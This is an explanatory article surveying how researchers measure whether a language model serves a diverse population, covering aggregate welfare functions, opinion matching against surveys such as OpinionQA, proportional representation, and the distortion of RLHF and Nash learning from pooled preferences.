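# Welfare, opinion matching and proportional representation as standards for judging how well an AI model serves a population

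## What is measured when people disagree about a model's answers

One language model may answer millions of people, who disagree on many subjects about what a good answer would be. Researchers have proposed several standards for judging how well a model serves such a population. *Aggregate welfare* adds up how satisfied each person is with the model. *Opinion matching* compares how often the model gives each answer with how often people in the population give it. *Proportional representation*, which comes from the theory of committee elections, requires that if a large enough group agrees on something, it gets something it supports.

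Abortion is a convenient example because pollsters have asked Americans about it for decades. Pew Research Center's *Public Opinion on Abortion* reports that 60% of US adults say abortion should be legal in all or most cases, and 38% say it should be illegal in all or most cases. The figures come from a January 2026 survey of 8,512 adults, described in *Majority of Americans Continue To Say Abortion Should Be Legal*.

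Suppose all of these adults put the question to the same model. Serving them could mean leaving them satisfied. A reply with one paragraph for each side might do that, even if few people find both paragraphs convincing. Serving them could also mean giving answers in the same proportions as the public, so that the model favors legality about six times in ten. Or it could mean that each camp gets something it can support. If the model offers several short statements about abortion, 38% of the public is surely a large enough group to expect one it agrees with.

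*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) draws a similar distinction with a hypothetical question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. One evaluator might check whether the model covers the defensible positions: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, or keep current access. Another might check whether the model gives those positions in proportions of 50%, 30% and 20%, if residents are split that way. A model could pass either test and fail the other, and neither test involves asking residents whether they liked the reply.

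### Whose preferences, and in what form

An evaluator computes any of these scores from the opinions or interests of a particular group of people, called the *reference population*. For the abortion question, it could be all US adults, only the people who use the product, or the residents of one state. Wu and Bodhwani note that a national average and an estimate for one age group are different targets even when both come from the same survey. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) asked in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* who the target population should be for a general-purpose model like ChatGPT, and left the question open.

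Whichever population is chosen, the people who supply the data are rarely a perfect sample of it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to simplified census data for the UK and the US. The participants as a whole still skewed White, Western and educated, and all spoke English.

Evaluators also have to decide what to collect from each person, and the choice limits which standards they can apply later. Kirk and colleagues collected ratings. Each participant wrote a prompt, read up to four replies from different models, and rated each reply on a slider running from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants didn't see. Such ratings are *cardinal*, meaning that the size of the numbers matters as well as their order.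 An evaluator can treat the number as the person's *utility*, a measure of how good an answer or a model is for that person, based on their own ratings or choices. Ratings capture how strongly people feel, but one person's 70 may mean the same as another's 50. Kirk and colleagues accept that their slider scores are less comparable between people than rankings are, and that sliders take more effort to use, which adds noise.

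The more common method is to show someone two replies and ask which is better. Pairwise choices and rankings are *ordinal*, meaning they record which replies a person prefers but not by how much. One can turn ratings into a ranking, but not the reverse. A hypothetical case with 100 people shows how much information a ranking can leave out.

| | Rating of reply A | Rating of reply B |
|---|---|---|
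| 60 people | 70 | 65 |
| 40 people | 10 | 80 |

These people prefer A by 60 to 40 when asked to choose. Yet the average rating is 46 for A and 71 for B, because the majority has only a weak preference and the minority has a strong one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case, in which each person makes a single comparison and a population where nobody cares either way can look identical to one split evenly between two groups with strong, opposing preferences. The paper also reports that two comparisons per person are enough to tell such populations apart, under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured.

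*Approvals* are simpler still. Each person says yes or no to each item, with no limit on the number of yeses. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, a 2025 paper on choosing which online comments to highlight, suggests treating a user's upvotes, likes and reactions as approvals. Approvals are the usual input for proportional representation because they show directly which people support the same item. They don't record how strongly people support an item, and they depend heavily on the threshold people use for saying yes. If everyone in the table approves of any reply they rate at 50 or more, B has the approval of all 100 people and A of only 60. If the threshold is 68, A still has 60 approvals but B has only 40.

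A missing upvote is also hard to interpret, because the user may have disliked the comment or never scrolled down to it. Wu and Bodhwani add that people sometimes engage with content they don't endorse, and that they can't choose a viewpoint they haven't been shown. Even a very diverse pool of raters may therefore be choosing among similar replies.

Survey answers can be added together to give an *opinion distribution*, which is the share of a population that gives each possible answer to a question, such as Pew's 60% and 38%. Good surveys have careful wording and known samples, which makes them attractive for comparing a model with the public. But survey answers that record what people think about abortion don't record which reply those people would want from a model.

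In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked each of 7,434 Americans for their positions on four of 20 contested issues, then had them rate one AI reply per issue. The replies answered prompts adapted from real Reddit posts, and participants did not know which model had written them. On every issue, at least one type of reply averaged more than 0.60 on a 0-to-1 approval scale both among supporters of the policy and among opponents.

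People's opinions still affected how they judged replies. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for a balanced reply than for one that argued their side. An evaluator therefore can't ignore people's positions when predicting their reactions, but can't use those positions as a substitute for the reactions either.

Before talking with AI models, PRISM participants said how important they found traits such as factuality and creativity. Their answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular replies, though Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the task's design may partly explain this. They also caution that even a well-measured preference may not match a person's well-being. For example, some participants want models to behave like humans, despite evidence that this can do harm.

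### Training on pooled preferences

Disagreement already matters during training, because many developers train models on human preferences through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. They start with a model trained on a large body of text, show paid annotators pairs of its replies, and record which reply each annotator prefers. From these choices they train a second program, the reward model, which gives any reply a single score r. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B at 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores give 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. The developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring replies more often, with a penalty for changing too much from the original.

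That procedure makes sense when annotators are all judging the same thing and some make mistakes, but it's less obviously right when they want different things. If 60% of annotators' choices favor A over B, the best-fitting reward model scores A about 0.41 points higher. The gap is the same whether 60 people in 100 firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, or all 100 waver and each pick A six times in ten. Sorensen and colleagues object that RLHF fits the "average" preference in this way and treats human variation as noise.

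The last stage of training can then widen the lead. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised version of the method, training multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's reward score and β, set by the developers, controls how strongly training favours replies with higher scores. If A and B start out equally likely, β is 10 and 60% of annotators prefer A to B, the trained model gives A about 98% of the time.

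Halpern and colleagues argue that when annotators really disagree, fitting a reward model amounts to combining their preferences into a collective decision, whether or not anybody intended it. *Social choice theory* is the study of voting rules and other ways of turning many preferences into one outcome. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should use it to decide which people give feedback, what sort of feedback they give, and how to aggregate it.

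### Four things an evaluator can score

So far "the model's answer" has meant several things. The simplest is a single piece of text. Stray and colleagues' study used replies of this type, and the balanced version had a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan et al., 2025) also uses single answers, but scores them by how many viewpoints they represent.

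However, two people who type the same words may get different replies, because a model typically assigns a probability to each possible reply and draws one at random. A model's *response distribution* is the probability with which it gives each possible answer to a question. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) obtained it by giving models multiple-choice poll questions and reading off the probability of each answer letter. An evaluator could instead draw many replies and count them, or ask the model to state percentages, but Wu and Bodhwani warn against treating the three methods as interchangeable.

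A *slate* is a fixed number, k, of items, such as statements, replies or models, chosen to represent a population. Voting theorists would call it a committee. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish et al., 2023) studies slates of statements that should represent a group of people. In its account, each person is entitled to one statement that represents them well, rather than to a slate that represents them tolerably on average.

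Finally, an evaluator can score a ranking of models. The best-known ranking is the public leaderboard LMArena, where visitors type a prompt, see replies from two unnamed models, and vote for one. The site pools the votes and fits Bradley–Terry scores to them, much as developers do with a reward model, but each score is for a whole model rather than a single reply. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) objects that pooling votes this way can erase conflicting preferences or let the larger group's preference dominate.

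*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six models, *a* to *f*, and two imaginary populations. In the first population, 60% rank the models in alphabetical order and 40% rank them in reverse. The second population consists of ten equal groups, each with a different ranking, but everyone ranks *a*, *b* or *c* first and *f* fourth. For each pair of models, the share of people who prefer one to the other is the same in both populations, so a leaderboard built on these shares lists the models from *a* to *f* in both.

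If each user tries the top three models, everyone in the second population finds their favourite, but 40% of users in the first find only the three they like least. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore treat the top k models in a ranking as a committee, so that they can check whether it leaves out a sizeable group of users.

A standard can tightly constrain one of these objects and not apply to another. Opinion matching suits a response distribution, but it is of little use for judging one fixed answer on abortion. A reply that argues for legality puts 100% of the weight on a view that 60% of people hold, and a reply that presents both sides doesn't pick a survey option at all. Opinion matching also doesn't apply to a ranking of models, because the ranking contains no opinions.

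Proportional representation depends on the number of places to fill, k. Its basic requirement, *justified representation*, protects groups that make up at least 1/k of the population and approve of some item in common. With 1,000 people and a slate of ten, any 100 people who approve of the same item are protected. With a single answer, k is 1, and the group has to include all 1,000. If the public supports abortion by 60% to 38%, neither side is large enough to be protected, and almost any single answer would pass. The 38% who oppose abortion would reach the threshold only with a slate of at least three.

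Aggregate welfare applies to all four objects, but only after the evaluator has decided how to measure each person's satisfaction with them. A person's satisfaction with a slate of ten statements might be their satisfaction with their favourite statement or their average satisfaction across all ten. Satisfaction with a ranking depends on whether people use only the top model or try several. The average satisfaction from a response distribution is not what any individual user experiences, since each user sees only one reply.

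## Scoring a model by aggregate welfare

Scoring a model by aggregate welfare requires a utility for each person and a rule for combining the utilities. Sorensen and colleagues define a general form of this test, the *jury-pluralistic benchmark*. The jury is the reference population or a sample of it. Each juror has a utility function that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number. A *welfare function* then combines the jurors' utilities into one score.

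RLHF's reward model also produces a single score, but without a separate score for each person. A jury-pluralistic benchmark keeps these individual scores, so anyone with the data can see who does badly under a model and recompute the overall score with a different welfare function.

A jury might mirror a country's population or deliberately overweight some people. Sorensen and colleagues give the example of online communities where under-represented users face extra harassment. Such a community could align its moderation software to a jury that features those users.

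Few jurors will rate thousands of replies, so evaluators often have to predict utilities instead of collecting them. They can train a separate reward model for each juror, but that may take a lot of data per person. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses a method that shares data between jurors by learning one set of reward functions for the whole jury, then describing each juror by the weight they put on each function. Ideally, Sorensen and colleagues would still have human annotators check the final evaluation.

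### From the average to the worst-off

Sorensen and colleagues suggest a family of welfare functions with one adjustable setting, α, which controls how much inequality counts against a model. For n people with utilities u₁ to uₙ, the score is:

w = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0, the formula gives the ordinary mean, or *utilitarian* welfare. The formula is undefined at α = 1, so the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the n utilities, takes its place. Economists call this *Nash welfare*, and in some settings maximizing it gives groups shares in proportion to their size. As α grows without limit, the score approaches the lowest utility in the population. This limit is called *Rawlsian*, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how the worst-off fare.

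Suppose five users rate two models from 1 to 10. Four of them give model M1 a 10 and the fifth gives it a 1. All five give model M2 a 7.

| α | Welfare function | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mean | 8.2 | 7 |
| 0.5 | | 7.5 | 7 |
| 1 | Geometric mean | 6.3 | 7 |
| 2 | Harmonic mean | 3.6 | 7 |
| No limit | Minimum | 1 | 7 |

M1 scores higher when α is below about 0.72, and M2 scores higher when α is above that. The ratings don't determine what α should be. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) note in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* that any welfare function satisfying six desirable axioms belongs to this family. But those axioms don't determine α either.

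*The Sign Estimator* (2025), a paper on RLHF for users with different preferences, defends the simple sum of utilities, which ranks models the same way the mean does. It argues that adding utilities follows from widely accepted axioms, but concedes in a footnote that the theorem it relies on concerns gambles, while its own utilities describe fixed outcomes. The difference matters because someone who rates one reply 10 and another 7 hasn't told us what risk of a terrible reply they would accept to get the better one.

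Sorensen and colleagues warn that utilitarian functions are open to "fanatical influence". If the scale has no upper limit, one user who reports a utility of 1,000 can outweigh a hundred users who report 5. Majoritarian functions carry the opposite risk, a tyranny of the majority. Sorensen and colleagues also mention the simpler option of counting the people above a set threshold. With a threshold of 5, M1 satisfies four of the five users and M2 satisfies all of them, but with a threshold of 8, M1 still satisfies four and M2 satisfies none.

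When a model's replies vary, evaluators must also decide whether to apply the welfare function to each user's expected utility or to the utilities users actually experience. Suppose every user would rate one possible reply 10 and another 1, and the model gives each reply half the time. Each user's expected utility is 5.5, so the mean, geometric mean and minimum are all 5.5. If the evaluator uses the 10s and 1s instead, the mean is still 5.5, but the geometric mean is about 3.2 and the minimum is 1. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), which studies when AI tools should ask users for clarification, uses the same family of functions and scores the outcomes people actually get.

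### Who chooses the model and who has to use it

Kirk and colleagues used average welfare to study whose feedback should count. They let groups of PRISM participants "choose" their favorite of the 21 models in the dataset, then calculated how well that choice suited other participants. This approximated the ideal experiment, which would have trained a separate model on each group's feedback and measured how well it suited everyone else.

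Kirk and colleagues formed these groups in seven ways. Four used random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from a sample matched to census data. The others used 100 people who were all men, all white, or all at least 45 years old. Each group's choice was the model its members rated highest on average. The researchers then imposed that model on the whole sample, on participants who weren't men, on non-white participants and on those under 45. They repeated the draws to see how much the results varied, and ran the study separately for the US and the UK.

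They measured welfare in two ways. *Mean rating* is each person's average rating of the model's opening replies, from 1 to 100, averaged across people. *Mean choice* is the share of a person's conversations featuring the model in which they rated its opening reply highest, also averaged across people.

Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model with low average welfare. Groups made up of one kind of person also tended to choose models that suited other people less well. For example, 100 American men generally made a worse choice for the US sample than 100 people drawn from that whole sample.

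More surprisingly, average welfare across the US sample was higher when 100 white Americans chose than when 100 representative Americans chose, but non-white participants were worse off. One plausible reason is that white participants were a majority of the sample. A group made up only of them would find the majority's favorite more reliably, and the majority's ratings have the most weight in the average.

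Even the best US model by mean choice had only a 45% chance of being a participant's top choice when it appeared. That is well above the 25% expected from random choice among four replies, but people still usually preferred another model. They were comparing it with at most three others, and Kirk and colleagues point out that the figure could only be lower if all 20 rivals were on offer.

These findings come from small samples (230 people in the rebalanced US sample), and Kirk and colleagues caution that some differences between groups could be noise. Groups also talked to the models about different things, so a group may have chosen a model that was good at its favorite topics. The UK results were similar, as were results that included estimated ratings for models a participant never saw. However, the models date from 2023 and were told to keep replies to 50 words or fewer, so the 45% figure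 can't be applied to current models.

Users still disagree about more recent models. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. All three work for Prolific, which recruited the participants. Each participant held one conversation with two unnamed models at once, for at least three turns, then chose a winner or declared a tie.

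Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model. But a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK.

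Petrova and colleagues weighted their results to match census data, so their reference population is much clearer than it would be for a website's visitors. However, their score is the number of points a model would be expected to win in a tournament against the other 27. It measures how often people prefer a model but not how satisfied they are with it, so readers cannot tell whether the older users who ranked Magistral lower found the model slightly worse or useless.

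Some other benchmarks apply welfare functions to a model's decisions rather than to its users' satisfaction. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) has 20 models distribute tasks among simulated recipients, and finds that most of them favor total productivity even when the result is very unequal. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) has models play games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma and scores the outcomes by the players' total utility and by Nash welfare. A model could do well on both benchmarks and still leave many of its users dissatisfied.

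### An experiment in which the welfare function made no difference

The choice of α had no detectable effect in one of the few experiments to test it on people, although it looks important in the example with M1 and M2. Bakker and colleagues, at DeepMind, built a system to help small groups find common ground. People in the UK, in groups of four or five, each wrote their opinion on a question such as whether to lower speed limits. A language model used these opinions to draft 16 statements that the group might agree on. A reward model then used each participant's written opinion to predict how much they would agree with each draft, and a welfare function combined the predictions to select a statement. The participants then rated their agreement on a seven-point scale.

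With the mean as the welfare function, the system worked fairly well. In about half of the rounds in the main evaluation, participants were initially on different sides of the question. In 41% of those rounds, the system produced a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with.

Bakker and colleagues then compared the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum. They expected statements selected for the highest predicted minimum to do best on the actual minimum rating, and likewise for the other functions. None of the three showed the expected advantage. In the only comparison that differed clearly from chance, statements selected by the mean had higher minimum ratings than statements selected by the minimum, the opposite of what they expected.

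Their explanation is that selecting for the mean already raised agreement among the people who disagreed most, so all three functions gave similar results. This fits their other data, in which statements selected by the mean had higher minimum and average ratings than those from simpler systems.

The choice of welfare function may still matter in other settings. The functions can only give different results if the options include something like M1, which most people love and someone hates. A model trained to write consensus statements and given the group's opinions may rarely draft such an option.

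The reward model may also have contributed. It learned from pairs of statements rated by the same person, so its training didn't establish whether a score of 3 for one person meant more agreement than a score of 2 for another. The system had to compare scores between people to find the least satisfied person.

### Comparing one person's ratings with another's

Bakker and colleagues say they assumed "for simplicity" that preferences were comparable between people. How much this assumption matters depends on the welfare function. Suppose the fifth user in the earlier example has the same opinions but reports them on a different scale.

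| Fifth user's ratings of M1 and M2 | Means | Geometric means | Minimums |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 (as before) | 8.2 and 7 | 6.3 and 7 | 1 and 7 |
| 10 and 70 (multiplied by ten) | 10 and 19.6 | 10 and 11.1 | 10 and 7 |
| 10 and 16 (nine points added) | 10 and 8.8 | 10 and 8.3 | 10 and 7 |

Multiplying the fifth user's ratings by ten reverses the order of the means and of the minimums, but M2 still has the higher geometric mean. Adding nine points to that user's ratings instead leaves M1 ahead by 1.2 on the mean, as before, but reverses the order of the geometric means and of the minimums. An evaluator who uses the mean therefore has to know that a one-point difference represents the same difference in welfare for everyone. Using the geometric mean requires knowing where each person's zero is, and using the minimum requires knowing that a 7 from one person means the same level of satisfaction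 as a 7 from another.

*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) develops the idea of a common unit into a formal theory, in which people's utilities are comparable exactly when a single unit can express all of them. It also shows that the most widely studied methods of combining preferences over gambles all amount to adding up utilities, and differ only in the unit they implicitly use. Choosing a unit therefore involves deciding how much each person's preferences should count. An evaluator can't use the theory to find out whether two people moving the same slider had the same unit in mind.

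One common remedy is to rescale each person's ratings so that their least favorite reply gets 0 and their favorite gets 1. This stops people from gaining influence by using extreme numbers, but it can also remove real differences in how much they care. In the earlier example, 60 people slightly preferred reply A, 40 strongly preferred reply B, and B had the higher average rating. After rescaling, the averages are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so A wins, as it would in a majority vote. With more than two replies, rescaling preserves some information about how strongly people prefer one reply to another, but it still assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone.

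Kirk and colleagues addressed this differently, with a mean-choice measure that depends only on which reply a person rated highest, so it isn't affected by how people use the slider. Its results were similar to those for mean rating, which makes it less likely that different rating habits produced their findings about who should choose the model. But mean choice would also score A above B, by 60% to 40%, and it avoids comparing strengths of preference between people only by leaving them out.

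### Whether choices reveal average utility

Developers usually train models on pairwise choices rather than ratings, and these choices may not contain enough information to maximize welfare. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three replies, A, B and C. Half the population values A at 1, B at 0.5 and C at 0, and the other half swaps the values of A and C.

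If a developer pools everyone's choices, each pair of replies is tied, so a reward model can't distinguish the three replies. This does no harm if the goal is to maximize mean utility, because every reply has a mean of 0.5. But B is the only reply that gives everyone a utility above 0, so it is best by the geometric mean or the minimum. Zhong and colleagues propose recording which party made each choice, learning a separate reward function for each party, and then applying a welfare function.

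Pooled choices can also hide large differences in average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average utility a training method can lose this way. They define a method's *distortion* as the highest average utility achievable with full knowledge of people's utilities, divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means that no utility is lost, while a distortion of 3 means that in some population the method achieves only a third of what was possible.

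The analysis assumes that each person's utility u lies between 0 and 1, and that a person chooses reply x over reply y with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))). This is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to one person at a time. The parameter β measures how reliably people choose the reply they like better, not the strength of training. At β = 0 everyone chooses at random, and at very high values people almost never choose the reply they like less.

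Suppose β is 5 and 100 people are choosing between two replies.

| | Utility of reply A | Utility of reply B | How often they choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 people | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| 80 people | 0 | 0.1 | 38% |
| Everyone | 0.2 on average | 0.08 on average | 50% |

A's average utility is two and a half times B's, yet people choose the two replies about equally often. If the 80 people valued B at 0.11 instead of 0.1, B would win 51% of comparisons and a developer would conclude that B was the better reply. This happens because choice probabilities level off as preferences get stronger. The minority cares ten times as much as the majority, but its choices are only about four times as far from an even split.

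To get a worst case, Gölz and colleagues add many more replies just like B. If all pairs are tied, no method can find A except by luck. They prove that when each person makes a single comparison, every method has a distortion of at least (β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)). This bound is 1.08 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10. As choices become more reliable, it becomes easier to tell which reply each person prefers but harder to tell how strongly they prefer it.

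*Nash learning from human feedback*, an alternative to RLHF, achieves this limit exactly. It looks for a random mix of replies that no other mix would beat, on average, in head-to-head choices, rather than giving each reply a reward score. RLHF does worse, particularly when developers require the trained model to stay close to the original one, as they usually do.

| | Distortion with no limit on changes to the model | Distortion when the model must stay close to the original |
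|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| RLHF | At least about β, and at most on the order of β² | Can grow exponentially with β |

The figures without a limit also apply to leaderboards that fit Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes.

A case with three replies shows how RLHF can go badly wrong. Let β be 10, and suppose that 9,998 of 10,000 people value C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. The other two value B at 1 and A and C at 0. Suppose also that nearly all the comparisons in the data compare A or B with C. A and B both lose almost every time, so their reward scores depend on rare wins. B wins about 2.5 of every 10,000 comparisons, mostly because of the two people who value it, while A wins about 2.2, so B gets a higher score than A.

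If the original model almost never produces C, training can't make C common without changing the model too much. So it must favor A or B, and it favors B because B scores higher. B's average utility is 0.0002, while A's is about 0.1, or 500 times as high.

This is an extreme case, since C has to appear in the comparisons roughly 22,000 times as often as A or B, or the data must include a huge number of replies similar to C. In practice, developers often compare replies drawn from the model they are training. For that case, Gölz and colleagues have proved only the smaller loss, of at least about β, and they don't know whether RLHF can have exponential distortion.

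The problem would also shrink if each person made many more choices. Gölz and colleagues note that if someone judged every pair of replies many times, their inconsistencies would show how strongly they felt. An evaluator could then work out that person's utilities, except for an unknown constant added to all of them. That is enough to find the reply with the highest mean utility, because adding a constant to all of one person's utilities doesn't change the difference between two replies' means. It isn't enough to find the reply with the highest geometric mean or minimum, because the constant can change which reply that is.

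Such inferences still involve comparing people. Gölz and colleagues give everyone the same β, so consistency of choice serves as the common unit of utility. If two people care equally about an answer but one clicks more carelessly, the careless one will seem to care less.

### Extending the guarantee to groups

A method with a good guarantee for the whole population may still serve some groups badly, much as average welfare in PRISM rose while non-white participants did worse. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) addresses this by letting a model give different replies to different people. Many AI products already have information about their users, such as custom instructions and past conversations.

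If the groups didn't overlap, a developer could run Nash learning on each one. But one user might be over 55, a parent and a coffee expert, and can receive only one mix of replies. Training a separate model for every combination of 20 overlapping groups could require more than a million models, most with hardly any data.

Brodkey and colleagues instead maintain one mix of replies for each group. The system serves each user a weighted blend of the mixes for all their groups. When a user compares replies, the system updates the mixes and weights for those groups. With enough comparisons, every group gets the same distortion limit that Nash learning achieves for the whole population. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, though small groups require more. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favorite reply, and the model is allowed to give it, distortion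 for that group approaches 1.

The guarantee compares each group's welfare with the best it could get from a single mix of replies served to all its members. A system that tailors replies to each user can do better. If half of users want one reply and half want another, any single mix yields an average utility of 0.5, while giving each user their favorite yields 1, so the distortion is 0.5.

Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They converted the ratings to utilities and simulated one comparison per person. They then measured distortion in six overlapping groups, including the whole population. Distortion for the group that did worst averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning.

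In a second test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. The averages were 1.07 and 1.36. Both tests assumed that people always choose the option they rated higher, and the theory offers no guarantee under that assumption. When choices were noisier (β = 4), the method's worst-group distortion for coffee was 1.09, below the theoretical limit of about 2.07.

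These losses are much smaller than the worst cases in the proofs, but the evidence is limited. One test concerns coffee, and the other uses ratings from a language model instead of people. The researchers also chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at part of the data. A developer using the method would have to name the groups in advance, and people in any group left out would get no guarantee of their own.

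Serving the coffees at random gave a worst-group distortion of 1.12, better than ordinary Nash learning. Nash learning raised the population's average welfare compared with random service, but left several groups worse off.

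## Scoring a model by how closely it matches public opinion

An evaluator can measure opinion matching with a survey that people have already answered and the model's answers to the same questions, so nobody has to rate the model's replies. This tests for what Sorensen and colleagues call *distributional pluralism*. A model has this property, for a given reference population, if it is as likely to give each answer to a prompt as that population is.

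Sorensen and colleagues expect the property to matter most in simulation, such as testing a survey before paying people to take it. They also warn that such a model would repeat harmful opinions as often as the public holds them, and that for many open-ended questions nobody has data on how often people give each answer.

### How OpinionQA works

Much of the later work builds on OpinionQA, a dataset Santurkar and colleagues made from 15 polls in Pew's American Trends Panel. The dataset has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as guns, privacy and health. For each question, they calculated the opinion distribution of all respondents and of 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats, widowed people and people aged 65 and over, using Pew's weights to correct for sampling bias.

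To get each model's response distribution, they took its probabilities for the answer letters, as described earlier, dropped the refusal option, and rescaled the rest to add up to 100%.

They then measured how far apart the two distributions were, using the *Wasserstein distance*. Suppose a question has four options in order.

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
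| Public | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

The distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the share of answers moved times the number of steps they move. Here, 10% of the model's answers must move from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" (one step), another 10% to "not much" (two steps) and another 10% to "not at all" (three steps). The distance is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.6.

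With N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, which is 3 here. The score for a question is found by dividing the distance by N − 1 and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8. A model's overall score is the average of its scores on all the questions, and a score of 1 means a perfect match.

Simpler measures ignore the order of the options. One is *total variation*, the share of the model's answers that would have to move to a different option to match the population. If everyone in the population answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is surely closer than one that always answers "not at all", but total variation is 100% for both. The Wasserstein distance is 1 for the first model and 3 for the second, so they score 0.67 and 0.

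A model can score high on this scale even when its answers reflect little about public opinion. For the example in the table, a model that gave each option 25% of the time would score 0.83, higher than the model shown.

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, and none matched US public opinion well. All 60 demographic groups were closer to the overall public than any model was. The gap between most models and the public was about as large as the gap between Democrats and Republicans on climate change.

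Training on human feedback made the match worse. Compared with political moderates, OpenAI's davinci, a *base model* trained only to predict text, scored 0.79, while the later text-davinci-003, trained on human feedback, scored 0.71. The later model typically put more than 99% of the probability on a single option, and its approval rating for Joe Biden was above 99%. Real Democrats disagree with each other much more than that, but an evaluator who compared only the most common answers would have missed this and called the model highly representative of them.

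Base models best matched the opinions of moderates and people with low incomes, while OpenAI's feedback-trained models best matched those of liberal, wealthy and well-educated people. All nine models were poor matches for people aged 65 and over, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

Santurkar and colleagues also tried steering the models toward 22 groups, for example by telling a model to pretend to be a Democrat. They used 500 contentious questions and kept the best of three prompts for each. Most models moved somewhat closer to the target group. But scores usually rose by similar amounts for every group, so the models still matched some groups better than others.

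"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" describes OpinionQA as a probe for understanding models and warns developers against optimizing for it indiscriminately. Closely matching some groups could mean reproducing racist views, and the paper also questions whether exactly matching the whole US public is always desirable.

### Training that narrows the range of answers

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues extended the approach to other countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They tested one Anthropic model, whose answers were closest to opinion in the US, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. When they asked the questions in Russian, the model's answers were no closer to Russian opinion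 than to American opinion.

Asking the model how someone from a particular country would respond moved its answers toward that country's, but sometimes much too far. About 31% of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked how a Russian would respond.

The model's answers were also much less varied than people's. When pollsters asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy. The model gave that answer a probability of 1.35%.

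Durmus and colleagues measured closeness with the *Jensen–Shannon distance*, which ignores the order of the options. If P is the public's distribution, Q is the model's and M is the average of the two, the distance is:

√(½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M))

The sums run over the answer options. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 for distributions that share no answers. If 60% of the public chose one of two options and a model chose it 99% of the time, the distance between them would be 0.45.

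Sorensen and colleagues used the same distance to compare models before and after *post-training*, the training that turns a base model into an assistant. These are the results against US answers to GlobalOpinionQA.

| | Distance before post-training | Distance after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| GPT-3 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The distance also rose for Japanese and German answers. The only exception was a personality questionnaire, on which GPT-3's distance fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Sorensen and colleagues treat the GPT-3 results with caution because they couldn't confirm that the two OpenAI models they compared were versions of the same model.

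A base model learns to give each continuation about as often as it appears in the training text, so it reflects some of the variety in what people write. RLHF doesn't train the model to match those frequencies. In the idealized case described earlier, it turned a 60% preference for a reply into a model that gives that reply 98% of the time.

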